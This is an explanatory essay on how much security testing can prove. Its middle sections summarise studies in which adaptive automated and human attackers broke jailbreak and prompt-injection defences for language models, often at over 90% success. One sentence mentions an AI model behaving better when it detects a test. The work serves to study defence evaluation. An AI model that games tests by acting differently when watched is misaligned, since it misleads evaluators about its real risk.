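A division-by-zero bug in the intrusion detector Suricata survived years of fuzzing until somebody read the code closely. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes the case in one sentence, sourced to a Twitter post, and doesn't report how many inputs the fuzzers had tried or why they missed the bug. The case shows that years of fuzzing can miss a bug, but not how often this happens.

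A fuzzer can run for a long time without finding a bug of this sort. Suppose a program divides by zero only when four particular bytes of the input have particular values, and a fuzzer chooses those bytes at random. One input in 4.3 billion will trigger the crash. At the speed of the libjpeg-turbo run, about 125 million inputs a day, the fuzzer should need around a month to find it. If the crash depends on eight bytes, it should need around 400 million years. In the eight-byte case, every estimate of the risk from random inputs would correctly be tiny. But a person who reads the line of code can see that the divisor might be zero and work out which input makes it so. Suricata's code is public, so an attacker could have done the same.

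## Why does a clean sample say less about an attacker who can choose?

Suppose the maker of a card-payment terminal forgot to remove a service menu that opens when someone enters a certain nine-digit code. There are a billion nine-digit codes, so testers who try 100,000 at random will miss the right one with a probability of about 0.9999. By the rule of three, they can then say that random codes open the menu less than about once in 33,000 attempts. But a former engineer at the company who remembers the code can open the menu every time.

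The testers' bound is correct, but it describes people who type random codes. The engineer has no reason to do that.

### The inputs tested and the inputs attackers send

Kaur states the point in general terms. Let Q be the distribution from which testers draw their inputs, and P the distribution of inputs that the system receives in use. Let h(x) be 1 if input x causes harm and 0 if it doesn't. A clean test on draws from Q puts an upper bound on the average of h under Q but not under P, because the harmful inputs may all lie in a region that has almost no probability under Q and almost all of the probability under P. In the terminal, that region is a single code, which has a probability of one in a billion under Q and, for the engineer, 1 under P.

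To carry the bound over from Q to P, the testers need an assumption that links the two. For example, they might assume that no input is more than k times as likely under P as under Q. Then

average of h under P = Σ P(x)h(x) ≤ k · Σ Q(x)h(x)

so the harm rate in use is at most k times the harm rate in the test. If k is 10, a bound of 0.57% in the test becomes 5.7% in use. Such an assumption can be reasonable for ordinary customers, whose habits the owner can observe. For the engineer, k is a billion and the bound is useless.

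Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar set of test prompts, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions from a log of chatbot conversations. On a scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and about 0.06 against the real questions. Kaur acknowledges that this matters little for security, because the log records ordinary use and attack prompts ought to look different. The useful comparison would be with real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Even a good collection would record attacks on older systems, and attackers who meet a new gate can change what they send.

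### The average and the worst case

The average success rate is Σ Q(x)h(x). The worst case is the largest value of h(x) over the inputs the threat model allows. For the terminal, the average is one in a billion and the worst case is 1. The average is what an owner needs when worrying about accidents, such as a customer's child playing with the keypad, but an owner who worries about attackers needs the worst case, or at least the worst an attacker could find. A claim that a list of attack paths is complete is a claim about the worst case, since it means h(x) is 0 for everything not on the list.

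Some attackers don't know the code but can learn it. Suppose the terminal beeps at the first wrong digit. An attacker then needs at most ten attempts to find the first digit and ten more to find the second, so ninety attempts are enough for all nine. The testers heard the same beeps during their 100,000 attempts, but they had chosen their codes in advance, so the beeps didn't affect what they tried. An *adaptive attacker*, who chooses each attempt based on the defence and earlier results, can therefore find a flaw in ninety attempts that random testing would take about a billion to find.

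### What repetition does without skill

Even an attacker who learns nothing can overcome a low success rate by trying often enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

A gate that has blocked all 520 attacks tried against it could still let through 0.57% of attacks. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of getting through at least once in about 120 attempts and a 99.7% chance in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower. If it is one in a million, the chance in 1,000 attempts is 0.1%.

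Published success rates often differ because the attacks were given different numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examine a study in which one attack method reached 89% of its goals against a chat model and a rival method reached 31%. The first method had produced 392 answers for each goal and picked the most promising, while the rival had produced one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures are weak evidence of which method is better.

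In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2, an older chat model from Meta, 160 supposedly harmful requests with no disguise. They asked for 50 answers to each, on a setting that made the answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success for the attacker. This figure overstates the harm because, as they point out, many of the requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

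The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which depends on why the gate fails. Two gates might each let through 1% of attacks for different reasons. The first fails at random, so any attack has a 1% chance each time. The second always stops the same 99 of a hundred possible attacks and never stops the other one. An attacker who picks one attack at random and repeats it 392 times has a 98% chance of getting through the first gate and a 1% chance of getting through the second. If the attacker instead sends each of the hundred attacks once, the chance is 63% for the first gate and 100% for the second.

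### What learning adds to repetition

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as sorting support tickets. They ran 945 contests across 21 scenarios. In each contest, an attacking model had up to 15 attempts and could read the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh on each attempt.

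| Defending model | Contests lost on the first attempt | Contests lost within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone could explain most of this rise. An attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 14% chance over 15 attempts, and even the two zeros are compatible with rates of almost 1%, because each comes from only 315 contests. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which every attacker had 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests (36%). Those without it won none of 36, which puts the 95% upper bound on their success rate at 8%. The experiment covered only three scenarios, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

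Attacks developed in this way tend to work best against the system they were developed on. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attempts, the replays worked in 67% of trials against the same model but only 12% against the other two. Blocking attacks recorded on other systems is therefore a fairly easy test for a gate.

Defenders can learn too. In another comparison, attackers won 31 of 54 contests against defenders that started fresh, but only 17 of 54 against defenders that remembered earlier attempts. A success rate measured against one kind of defender may be wrong for the other, even when the underlying model is the same.

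### Why a hundred probes count as one trial

Kaur counts an expert's campaign of a hundred probes as one trial because an early reply can influence every later probe. If the expert takes an early refusal to mean that the gate checks for certain words, the remaining probes may all be attempts to avoid those words. They may all fail because the gate checks for something else, in which case one wrong guess has produced nearly a hundred failures.

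Counting trials this way changes the bound a lot. At 95% confidence, a hundred independent attacks without a success would give an upper bound of about 3% on the success rate, while one campaign without a success gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that a fresh campaign would succeed.

So one failed campaign says almost nothing about how often such campaigns succeed. It can still be good evidence that the gate is safe, as with the skilled team that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. ("Safe" here means that the owner would accept the risk, so a good team may occasionally break a safe gate too.) Let q₁ be the first of these rates and q₀ the second. Kaur measures the evidence from one failure in bits, where one bit changes the odds by a factor of two:

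κ = |log₂((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))|

With the illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence. If both rates were 0.9, it would give none, because the team would be equally likely to fail against either kind of gate.

Evaluators measure q₁ on a positive control, a system known to be weak. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their testers break them.

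A few controls are not enough to estimate q₁ precisely. If the team breaks nine weak systems out of ten, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If q₀ is 0.1 and the true q₁ is about 56%, a failed campaign only halves the odds. The control also has to resemble the real target. A team that finds every crude flaw planted for it may still miss a subtle one, and an AI model that behaves better when it detects a test will be harder to break in the test than in use.

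The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate, because evaluators would need a system they know to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound for q₀ instead, which is cautious because it makes a failed campaign count for less.

### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Defences against *adversarial examples*, images altered so slightly that people don't notice but an image classifier gets them wrong, have repeatedly passed their original tests and later been broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Each had been published with the claim that it would hold against attackers who knew how it worked. The usual attack programs search for a harmful image by following the slope of the classifier's error. Seven of the defences relied on making that slope useless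 as a guide, so the programs failed to find harmful images that still existed. With better search methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They also recommend checking whether an attack program works at all. If the program may alter an image without any limit, it should fool every classifier every time. If it doesn't, the program is faulty, and its failure under stricter limits is not evidence that the defence works. This check serves as a positive control without requiring a second, weaker system.

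*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing such defences, calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". It asks evaluators to show that every attack that might work is ineffective. A list of blocked attacks cannot show this by itself.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen recent defences and got round all of them using only well-known tools. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an "adaptive attack" from an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

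Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so getting round all thirteen does not show how many defences fail in general. Getting round a defence meant reducing the classifier's accuracy well below the published figure, though not always to zero. They do not claim that the techniques are worthless, and some defences have held up. One of the nine in the 2018 study trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could sometimes fool it, but their results did not contradict its authors' claims.

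Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same pattern in defences for language models. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks, which draw out answers that the developer meant to block, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with the new ones. Another defence failed 76% of the time against an attacker with no explicit knowledge of how it worked, and 95% against one with full knowledge.

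These rates describe attackers with large budgets and an attack chosen to suit each defence. Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that takes. A casual attacker would do worse, and the researchers accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. But their automated attacks were not the strongest possible. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 people who entered a competition collectively succeeded in every case. Part of that gap may come from the number of people trying.

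### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since built a much stronger automated attacker, a language model that it trained to attack its other models and then used in training GPT-5.6. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *GPT-Red*. In an earlier experiment with a simpler attacker, they had found that refining attempts one after another worked better than making independent attempts with the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

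GPT-5.6's failure rate varied widely between tests. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks that people had written for a 2025 competition, the model resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario and could test them on the model first, it succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. On other sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, the model failed between 11% and 50% of the time. An evaluator who only replayed the human attacks would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

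The figure of less than 4% could overstate or understate how often real attackers would succeed. The test left out the other protections in OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably find it harder. But GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and an attacker with different habits might do better than GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues say that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not consider, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images and long conversations. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own product.

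An automated attacker can become more successful while its search narrows. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a small experiment in which one language model was trained three times to attack another. The attacker's first-attempt success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while the variety of its attacks on any given goal fell to 61–63% of its original level. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and found that training it against many different defenders helped.

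Using several attackers also widens the search. Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best model alone, though the three also used three times as many contests.

### What a failed campaign is still worth

According to Nasr and colleagues, an empirical evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A failed attack is still a reason to trust the defence more if it was a serious attempt that could easily have succeeded. Nasr and colleagues note that in cryptography and computer security, people consider a defence robust when the strongest attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it.

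How much more confident an owner should be after a failed attack depends on what they believed beforehand. An owner who has read about these broken defences might think there is a 90% chance that a new gate is unsafe. If a team with Kaur's illustrative rates of 0.9 and 0.1 attacks the gate and fails, the odds that it is unsafe fall from 9:1 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. If a second, independent team also fails, the chance falls to 10%, and after a third failure it is about 1%.

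The second and third failures provide this much evidence only if the teams would miss different things. If all three teams had the same training and would break the same gates, the owner would learn nothing from the second and third failures and should stay at 50%. An owner who can afford three campaigns should therefore look for teams with different methods and give each team the details of how the gate works.

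## When can a finite number of checks prove that nothing was missed?

A finite number of checks, occasionally as few as three, can settle every case when a known fact about the problem limits what can happen between the samples. Yin's claim that no amount of sampling can show a list to be complete does not hold for such problems. The limiting fact has to come from somewhere other than the samples, such as a formula, a wiring diagram or a law of physics.

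### A few cases that stand for all the others

Is n³ + 2n divisible by 3 for every whole number n? Momot (2025), in *Escaping Cantor's Find-Fix Cycle*, a set of conference slides, uses this question to illustrate software testing and tries −5, 0 and 1. (The slides give the value at −5 as −35, which is not divisible by 3. The correct value is −135, which is.)

Three tests can prove the claim, but not those three. When n goes up by 3, the value of n³ + 2n goes up by

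(n + 3)³ + 2(n + 3) − (n³ + 2n) = 9n² + 27n + 33 = 3(3n² + 9n + 11)

which is a multiple of 3. So if two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3, the claim is true for both or false for both. The only possible remainders are 0, 1 and 2. Testing n = 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 3 and 12, all divisible by 3, so the claim holds for every whole number. Momot's −5 and 1 both leave a remainder of 1, and none of the three tests covers a remainder of 2.

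The proof depends on the algebra as much as on the tests. If a hidden program produced the values, the same three tests would show nothing about n = 1,000, because the programmer might have made an exception for that number.

Software testers often sort inputs into groups that they expect a program to treat alike, then try one input from each group. This proves that nothing was missed only if somebody has shown that the program treats all the inputs in each group alike. For example, a tester can try a firewall on all 65,536 possible port numbers, using a single sender address. This shows everything the firewall blocks if it filters only by port number. If it also filters by sender address, the tests cover only the address the tester used.

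### Polynomials

The degree of a polynomial in x is its highest power of x. A polynomial of degree d equals zero for at most d values of x, unless it is zero everywhere. So if two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 points, they are identical, because their difference is zero at d + 1 points and must therefore be zero everywhere. For example, (x + 1)(x − 1) and x² − 1 both have degree 2, so checking three points is enough to prove that they are always equal. At 0, 1 and 2, both give −1, 0 and 3.

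Certainty takes many more points when a polynomial has more variables. Lipton (2009) explains in *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma* that a tester who can only evaluate a polynomial of degree d in n variables may need as many as (d + 1)^n points to be certain that it is zero everywhere. For degree 5 and ten variables, that is about 60 million points.

Random points do almost as well with far less work. Suppose the polynomial is not zero everywhere, and the tester draws each variable at random from a set S of possible values. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the bound

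probability that the polynomial is zero at the random point ≤ d/|S|

where |S| is the number of values in S. With degree 5 and a million values, a tester who tries one random point will be fooled at most 5 times in a million. DeMillo and Lipton published a version of this result in 1978 for people who test programs, and Kim and Tan (2023), in *The Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, give a proof that a computer has checked.

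Checking one random point provides strong evidence here because the lemma rules out small differences. A polynomial of degree 5 is either zero everywhere or nonzero at 999,995 or more of every million points. No such rule applies to a gate that has blocked 520 attacks, so its true failure rate could still be 0.1%, or one in a million.

The tester has to know the degree in advance. Suppose a program accepts a million possible passwords and outputs 1 for the secret one and 0 for the other 999,999. A polynomial with these values exists, but it is zero at 999,999 points without being zero everywhere, so its degree is at least 999,999. The lemma's bound, d/|S|, is then almost 1, which is too weak to be useful.

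### A limit on how fast something can change

Suppose a robot arm can move at most 10 metres per second, and a camera photographs it every hundredth of a second. In every photograph, the arm is at least 10 centimetres from the wall. Every moment is within 0.005 seconds of a photograph, and the arm can move at most 5 centimetres in that time, so it was never less than 5 centimetres from the wall.

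In general, if a function changes by at most L per unit and is at least m at grid points that are h apart, then between those points it is at least

m − Lh/2

For the robot arm, L = 10, h = 0.01 and m = 0.1, so the formula gives 0.05 metres. If the photographs were 0.03 seconds apart, the formula would give −0.05 metres, and the arm could have hit the wall between photographs.

This method can also find the answer that Yin's kind of substitution check misses in the earlier problem, which requires the maximum of |x − a| + 1 on the interval from 0 to 2 to equal 3. Moving a changes each distance |x − a| by at most the amount of the move, so the maximum changes by at most 1 per unit of a. Suppose a program calculates the maximum at every hundredth from a = −1 to a = 3, which takes 401 calculations. If the result at a point differs from 3 by more than 0.005, no solution lies within 0.005 of that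 point. This excludes the whole interval except for tiny regions around 0 and 2, and the program finds that 0 and 2 are both solutions.

The samples do not rule out another solution at, say, 0.003. Denser sampling could make the regions arbitrarily small, but proving that each region contains exactly one solution requires a further argument.

The speed limit has to come from knowledge of the arm's motor, not from the photographs, because an arm that darted to the wall and back between two photographs would look slow in both. The number of checks also grows quickly with the number of inputs. For ten inputs between 0 and 1, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has about 10^20 points. Even that grid would be too coarse for L = 10 and m = 0.1, because the middle of each cell is about 0.016 from the nearest grid point.

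### Machines with a limited number of states

Some devices have a few internal states, and their response to an input depends on which state they are in. For example, inserting a coin into a locked turnstile unlocks it. Pushing the turnstile while it is unlocked lets one person through and locks it again, but pushing it while it is locked leaves it shut.

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why no finite set of tests can show that an unknown machine always behaves as specified. If the longest test has N inputs, the machine may behave correctly for N inputs and then go wrong. Peleska (2008) calls this the "time-bomb problem".

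A limit on the number of states solves this problem, as Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, proved. Chow's tests bring the machine into each state, try every input there, and then add inputs that reveal which state the machine has reached. For the turnstile, a push reveals the state, because only an unlocked turnstile opens. If the tester knows that the turnstile has at most two states, three tests are enough:

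- Push, push: it stays shut both times.
- Coin, coin, push: it opens at the push.
- Coin, push, push: it opens at the first push and stays shut at the second.

A push at the start and a push after a coin have different results, so the turnstile must be in a different state each time. By assumption, it has no other states. The tests also show which state each input leads to. These facts determine how the turnstile responds to any sequence of coins and pushes, however long.

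Suppose a dishonest manufacturer makes the turnstile open for free on every third push in a row. This turnstile passes all three tests, but it needs a third state to count the pushes, so it breaks the assumption. A tester who allowed for three states would have to include longer tests, such as three pushes in a row, and would catch it.

Allowing for more states quickly increases the number of tests needed. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives a bound on the number of tests, and each extra state multiplies that bound by the number of possible inputs. The payment terminal with the nine-digit service code needs nine extra states, eight to track how much of the code someone has entered and one for the open menu. With ten digits on the keypad, those nine states multiply the bound by a billion, which is also the number of possible codes.

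Chow tried the method with pencil and paper on three designs. A graphics command language with 7 states and 18 inputs needed about 400 test sequences, which revealed eight errors. A process-control module with 5 states and 4 inputs needed 48, which revealed a subtle error that simpler tests could have missed. A telephone switching system needed 135, but Chow verified only a few and found no errors. In each trial, Chow assumed that the correct version had as many states as the design under test. Chow acknowledges that this number comes from human judgement, and the proof no longer applies if the estimate is too low.

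Vaandrager and Melse think that testers of a black box usually can't sensibly set a low limit on its number of states, since each additional yes/no variable in a program can double that number. They instead propose assuming that every state is within k inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k, and they prove that several existing kinds of test suite, including Chow's, already cover all such machines. This helps with programs that have many states close to the familiar ones, but not with the payment terminal, whose menu is nine inputs away.

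### Combinations of a few settings

The control panel with forty on/off switches has 1.1 trillion combinations. Suppose the vault opens whenever two particular switches are in particular positions, however the other 38 are set. Nine tests are then enough to open it, even if the tester doesn't know which two switches matter.

The first of the nine tests has every switch on. Each switch is also on in exactly three of the other eight tests, with a different set of three for each switch. There are 56 such sets, enough for forty switches. Any two switches are both on in the first test. Because their sets of three differ, each switch is on in some test where the other is off. The two sets cover at most six of the eight tests, so both switches are off in at least two. The nine tests therefore cover all four on/off combinations for every pair of switches.

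A set of tests like this is a *covering array*. Larger arrays cover every combination of three settings, or four, or more. An array is complete if no failure depends on a combination of more settings than the array covers. NIST researchers studied past failures in several kinds of software and found that most depended on only one or two settings and none on more than six.

That is useful evidence about accidental faults, but it doesn't prove that six is the limit for the next program, and it is weak evidence about sabotage. If someone has wired the vault to open for one exact combination of all forty switches, the nine tests cover nine of the 1.1 trillion possibilities. Even for accidental faults, a covering array doesn't cover failures that depend on settings the tester didn't list or on the order in which people change the settings.

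### Checking a count with random numbers

Another way to show that a list is complete is to find out how many solutions there are. If there are exactly k solutions and k different candidates pass substitution, none is missing.

Counting all the solutions can take an enormous amount of work, but checking someone else's count can be much easier. In the *sumcheck protocol*, a verifier asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions. The prover might be running a solver that has enumerated every solution. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) developed the method in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* for a different sum, the permanent of a matrix. They credit Babai and Fortnow, and also Shamir, with protocols that count the solutions of a logical formula.

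Suppose a small vault has three switches, x, y and z, and opens when z is on and at least one of x and y is on:

(x OR y) AND z

The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for on and 0 for off. University of Washington's *IP = PSPACE*, a set of lecture notes, gives the rules. "x AND y" becomes xy, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and "x OR y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. The vault's formula becomes

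g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

The polynomial g equals 1 for every combination that opens the vault and 0 for every other combination, so the sum of g over all eight combinations is the number of solutions. g also has values at numbers such as x = 5, which don't correspond to any switch setting, and the check relies on these values. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number, here 101.

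The prover claims that there are 3 solutions. The check then runs as follows:

1. The prover adds up g over all settings of y and z, leaves x as a variable, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, which matches the claim. The verifier then draws a random number, say 5, and puts it in for x, which gives 6. The prover now has to show that g adds up to 6 over y and z when x is 5.
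2. The prover sends the sum over z with y as the variable, 5 − 4y. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6, as required. The verifier draws 20 for y and gets −75, which is the same as 26 because the two differ by 101.
3. The prover sends 26z. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 0 + 26 = 26. The verifier draws 3 for z and gets 78.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 20, 3) without the prover's help. The result is −225, which is the same as 78 after adding 3 × 101, so the verifier accepts the count.

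Suppose the prover had hidden one solution by claiming only 2. The honest message x + 1 would have revealed the true total, so the prover would have to send a different line, such as 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, and these two meet at x = 1. When the verifier draws 5, the false line gives 10 and the true one gives 6, so the prover has another false claim to support with another false line. The verifier catches the lie at the last step unless one of the random numbers falls where a false line meets the true one. The chance of that happening is at most 1 in 101 in each round, or about 3% over the three rounds.

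A larger prime reduces the chance of error. According to Katz's *ZK Proofs*, the chance of accepting a wrong sum is at most the sum of the variables' degrees divided by the number of values the verifier can draw from. For a formula with forty switches, a degree of at most 10 in each variable, and a prime near 2^61, that chance is less than one in a quadrillion. The verifier checks forty short messages and evaluates the polynomial once. The prover does far more work because its workload still grows with the number of combinations, here 1.1 trillion (ZKProof, 2020).

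Being adaptive doesn't help a dishonest prover much, because the prover sees each random number only after sending the message it is used to test. According to lecture notes from Georgetown University, the error bound has to hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

If the verified count is 3 and someone has listed two combinations that open the vault, one is missing, though the count doesn't reveal which. If the count is zero, no combination opens the vault. Nobody knows a short certificate for claims of this kind in general. Lund and colleagues write that researchers had generally believed that even an exchange of questions and answers could not prove the hardest of them. Sumcheck uses such an exchange to prove them, with a small chance of error.

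If an exact formula defines what counts as a solution, random checks can establish beyond any practical doubt that none was missed. The verifier can use the formula to test a claim about all the combinations at random points, where a false claim would almost certainly fail.

### Random audits of a fixed set

Random checks are much weaker when one false entry leaves the others unchanged. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for companies that pay a cloud provider to train an AI model further on their data. The provider divides the work into blocks and sends the client a hash of the data at the edges of each block. A hash is a short code that would no longer match if the provider changed the data later. The client then picks some blocks at random and has protected hardware repeat their calculations.

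The table shows the chance of finding at least one altered block in a job with 1,000 blocks.

| Altered blocks | Client checks 10 | Client checks 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% |

The client would have to check 950 of the 1,000 blocks to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered one. Jin and colleagues therefore note that a cheating provider does best by altering as few blocks as possible.

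A small audit works well against kinds of cheating that require altering many blocks. A provider who skips 10% of the training steps alters about 10% of the blocks. In another example, an attacker plants 1,401 poisoned training samples, which affect at least 22 of the blocks where data enters the model. A client who checks a random 10% of those input blocks has a 90% chance of catching the poisoning.

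These figures depend on the provider sending the hashes before learning which blocks the client will check. Otherwise, it could do those blocks honestly and cheat on the rest. The set also has a known size, so a client can check all 1,000 blocks and be certain that none is altered. The possible attacks on a gate usually don't form a fixed set, since an attacker can write a new one after the test.

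### Why text rarely offers a usable limit

None of these methods carries over easily to the text that people send to a language model. The number of possible texts is finite, because every model has a maximum input length, but it is far too large to try them all. If a model accepts up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^5000 possible texts of exactly 1,000 tokens. Peleska notes that every real computer likewise has a finite number of states, but too many for equivalence testing to be practical.

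Testers would therefore need a fact that lets a few texts stand for the rest, and nobody has found one that covers all attacks. Nobody has proven a way to sort texts into a small number of groups whose members a model treats alike. A slope limit is hard to use because replacing one word with another is a jump, with no texts in between to limit how much the answer changes. Covering arrays give no guarantee because nobody has shown that an attack depends on at most six words. Sumcheck would need an exact formula for which texts lead to a harmful answer, and a prover able to sum that formula over all texts.

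It is often easier to limit what the text can cause. Momot recommends constrained interfaces to avoid searching an endless space. Suppose an AI agent can request only 12 actions, on behalf of three kinds of user, with or without a manager's approval, which makes 72 cases. A gate allows or refuses each request. If a tester can confirm from the gate's code that its decision depends on nothing else, they can try all 72 cases and know exactly which requests the gate allows, whatever text the agent has read.

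## How can every attack path in a system be listed or ruled out?

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database, and an attacker could use any of these six links in its network:

- a: internet to web server
- b: internet to VPN, the service through which staff connect from home
- c: web server to database
- d: VPN to database
- e: web server to build server, the machine that assembles new versions of the website
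- f: build server to database

A tester finds two attack paths from the internet to the database, one through the web server and one through the VPN. The company cuts links c and d. The tester repeats both attacks, and both fail. But an attacker can still go from the web server to the build server and on to the database.

Anyone who draws these links as arrows will see the third path. In a network with thousands of machines, people would probably overlook some paths, but a program can find them all or show that there are none.

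### Asking for another path until none is left

A *SAT solver* is a program that takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or reports that the formula is *unsatisfiable*, meaning that no such values exist. To use one here, let each letter be true if the attacker's path uses that link. In the original network, before the company cut anything, a path has to obey four rules:

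- Exactly one of a and b is true, because the path leaves the internet by one link.
- If a is true, exactly one of c and e is true, because the path also has to leave the web server. If a is false, so are c and e.
- b and d are both true or both false.
- e and f are both true or both false.

There are 64 ways to set six letters to true or false, and the solver looks for one that obeys all the rules. After each answer, the user adds a rule that forbids it and asks again:

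1. The solver returns a and c, the path through the web server. The user forbids a and c together.
2. The solver returns b and d, the path through the VPN. The user forbids b and d together.
3. The solver returns a, e and f, the path through the build server. The user forbids those three together.
4. The solver reports that the rules are now unsatisfiable.

The fourth answer proves that the list of three paths is complete. A tester who stops after two paths may simply have run out of ideas, but the solver stops only when no path is left. (Networks with loops need extra rules, because otherwise the solver could return a path with an unconnected loop beside it.)

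Solvers are complicated programs and can have bugs, so many of them also write a log of their reasoning. For the fourth answer, the log could look like this:

| Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| b is false | b requires d, and the user has forbidden b and d together |
| a is true | Either a or b has to be true |
| c is false | The user has forbidden a and c together |
| e is true | a requires c or e |
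| f is true | e requires f |
| Contradiction | The user has forbidden a, e and f together |

A small program can check that each line of the solver's proof follows from the rules and the lines above it. This checker doesn't need to search for anything or use any information about how the solver found the proof, so an owner who trusts the checker doesn't have to trust the solver. For hard problems the proof can be enormous, since there is no known way to give every claim of this kind a short one. The proof also covers only the six links in the formula, so it wouldn't reveal a seventh that nobody had recorded.

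### Listing paths and ruling them out

The company can check its repair without the whole list by setting c and d to false and asking the solver for any path. The solver returns a, e and f. If the company also cuts f and asks again, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", because no link leads into the database any more.

Searching machine by machine takes far less work in a large network than listing every path. Suppose an attacker has to pass through forty stages, with a choice of two machines at each. There are 2^40 paths, about 1.1 trillion, but only eighty machines. A program can start at the internet, mark every machine that a link leads to, and repeat this from each newly marked machine until it finds no more. If the database is still unmarked, no path to it exists. The set of marked machines is a certificate of this, because anyone can check that no link leads from a marked machine to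 an unmarked one.

The full list helps the company decide what to cut. Cutting c, d and f blocks all three paths, and skipping any one of those cuts would leave a path open. Cutting only a and d would also block all three, since both paths through the web server begin with a. But cutting a would take the website offline, so the company may still prefer the three cuts.

### Attack graphs

A list of links is too simple for many attacks, because a step may become possible only after another one. For example, an attacker might need to find a password on the web server before logging in to the build server. A program must therefore track which machine the attacker is on and what the attacker has gained so far. Each combination of these facts is a *state*, and an *attack graph* shows every way to get from the starting state to a state the owner wants to prevent.

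A paper in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) describes a tool that builds attack graphs by *model checking*, in which a program examines all the states that a system can reach. The user describes the network and each kind of step an attacker can take, including what the step requires and what it changes. An ordinary model checker stops at the first way to break the security rule, but this tool uses a modified checker that finds every reachable state from which the attacker can still succeed and keeps all the steps between those states. The researchers proved that a sequence of steps breaks the rule in the model if and only if it appears in the graph as an attack, so the graph is correct and complete for that model.

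The example has two machines behind a firewall. The attacker wants full control of the second machine, which runs a database, without setting off an alarm. In one attack, the attacker takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-login service, makes the second machine trust the first, logs in to it from there, and then uses another flaw to gain full control. The alarm system watches traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines, so it can catch only the first step.

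The description of this small network contains 91 bits, which allow about 2.5 × 10^27 combinations, but only 101 are reachable. The tool built the graph in about five seconds. After the researchers added two machines, four kinds of step and some further details, there were 6,190 reachable states. The new graph had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build on a computer of that time. Model checking took only five minutes of the two hours, and the slow part was generating the graph.

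Finding the smallest set of steps to prevent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The researchers also give a fast procedure that removes one kind of step after another until the attacker can no longer succeed, but it can remove more than necessary. In the six-link network, cutting b, then c, then a would block every path, but cutting c was unnecessary. Trying to restore each link in a second pass would reveal this.

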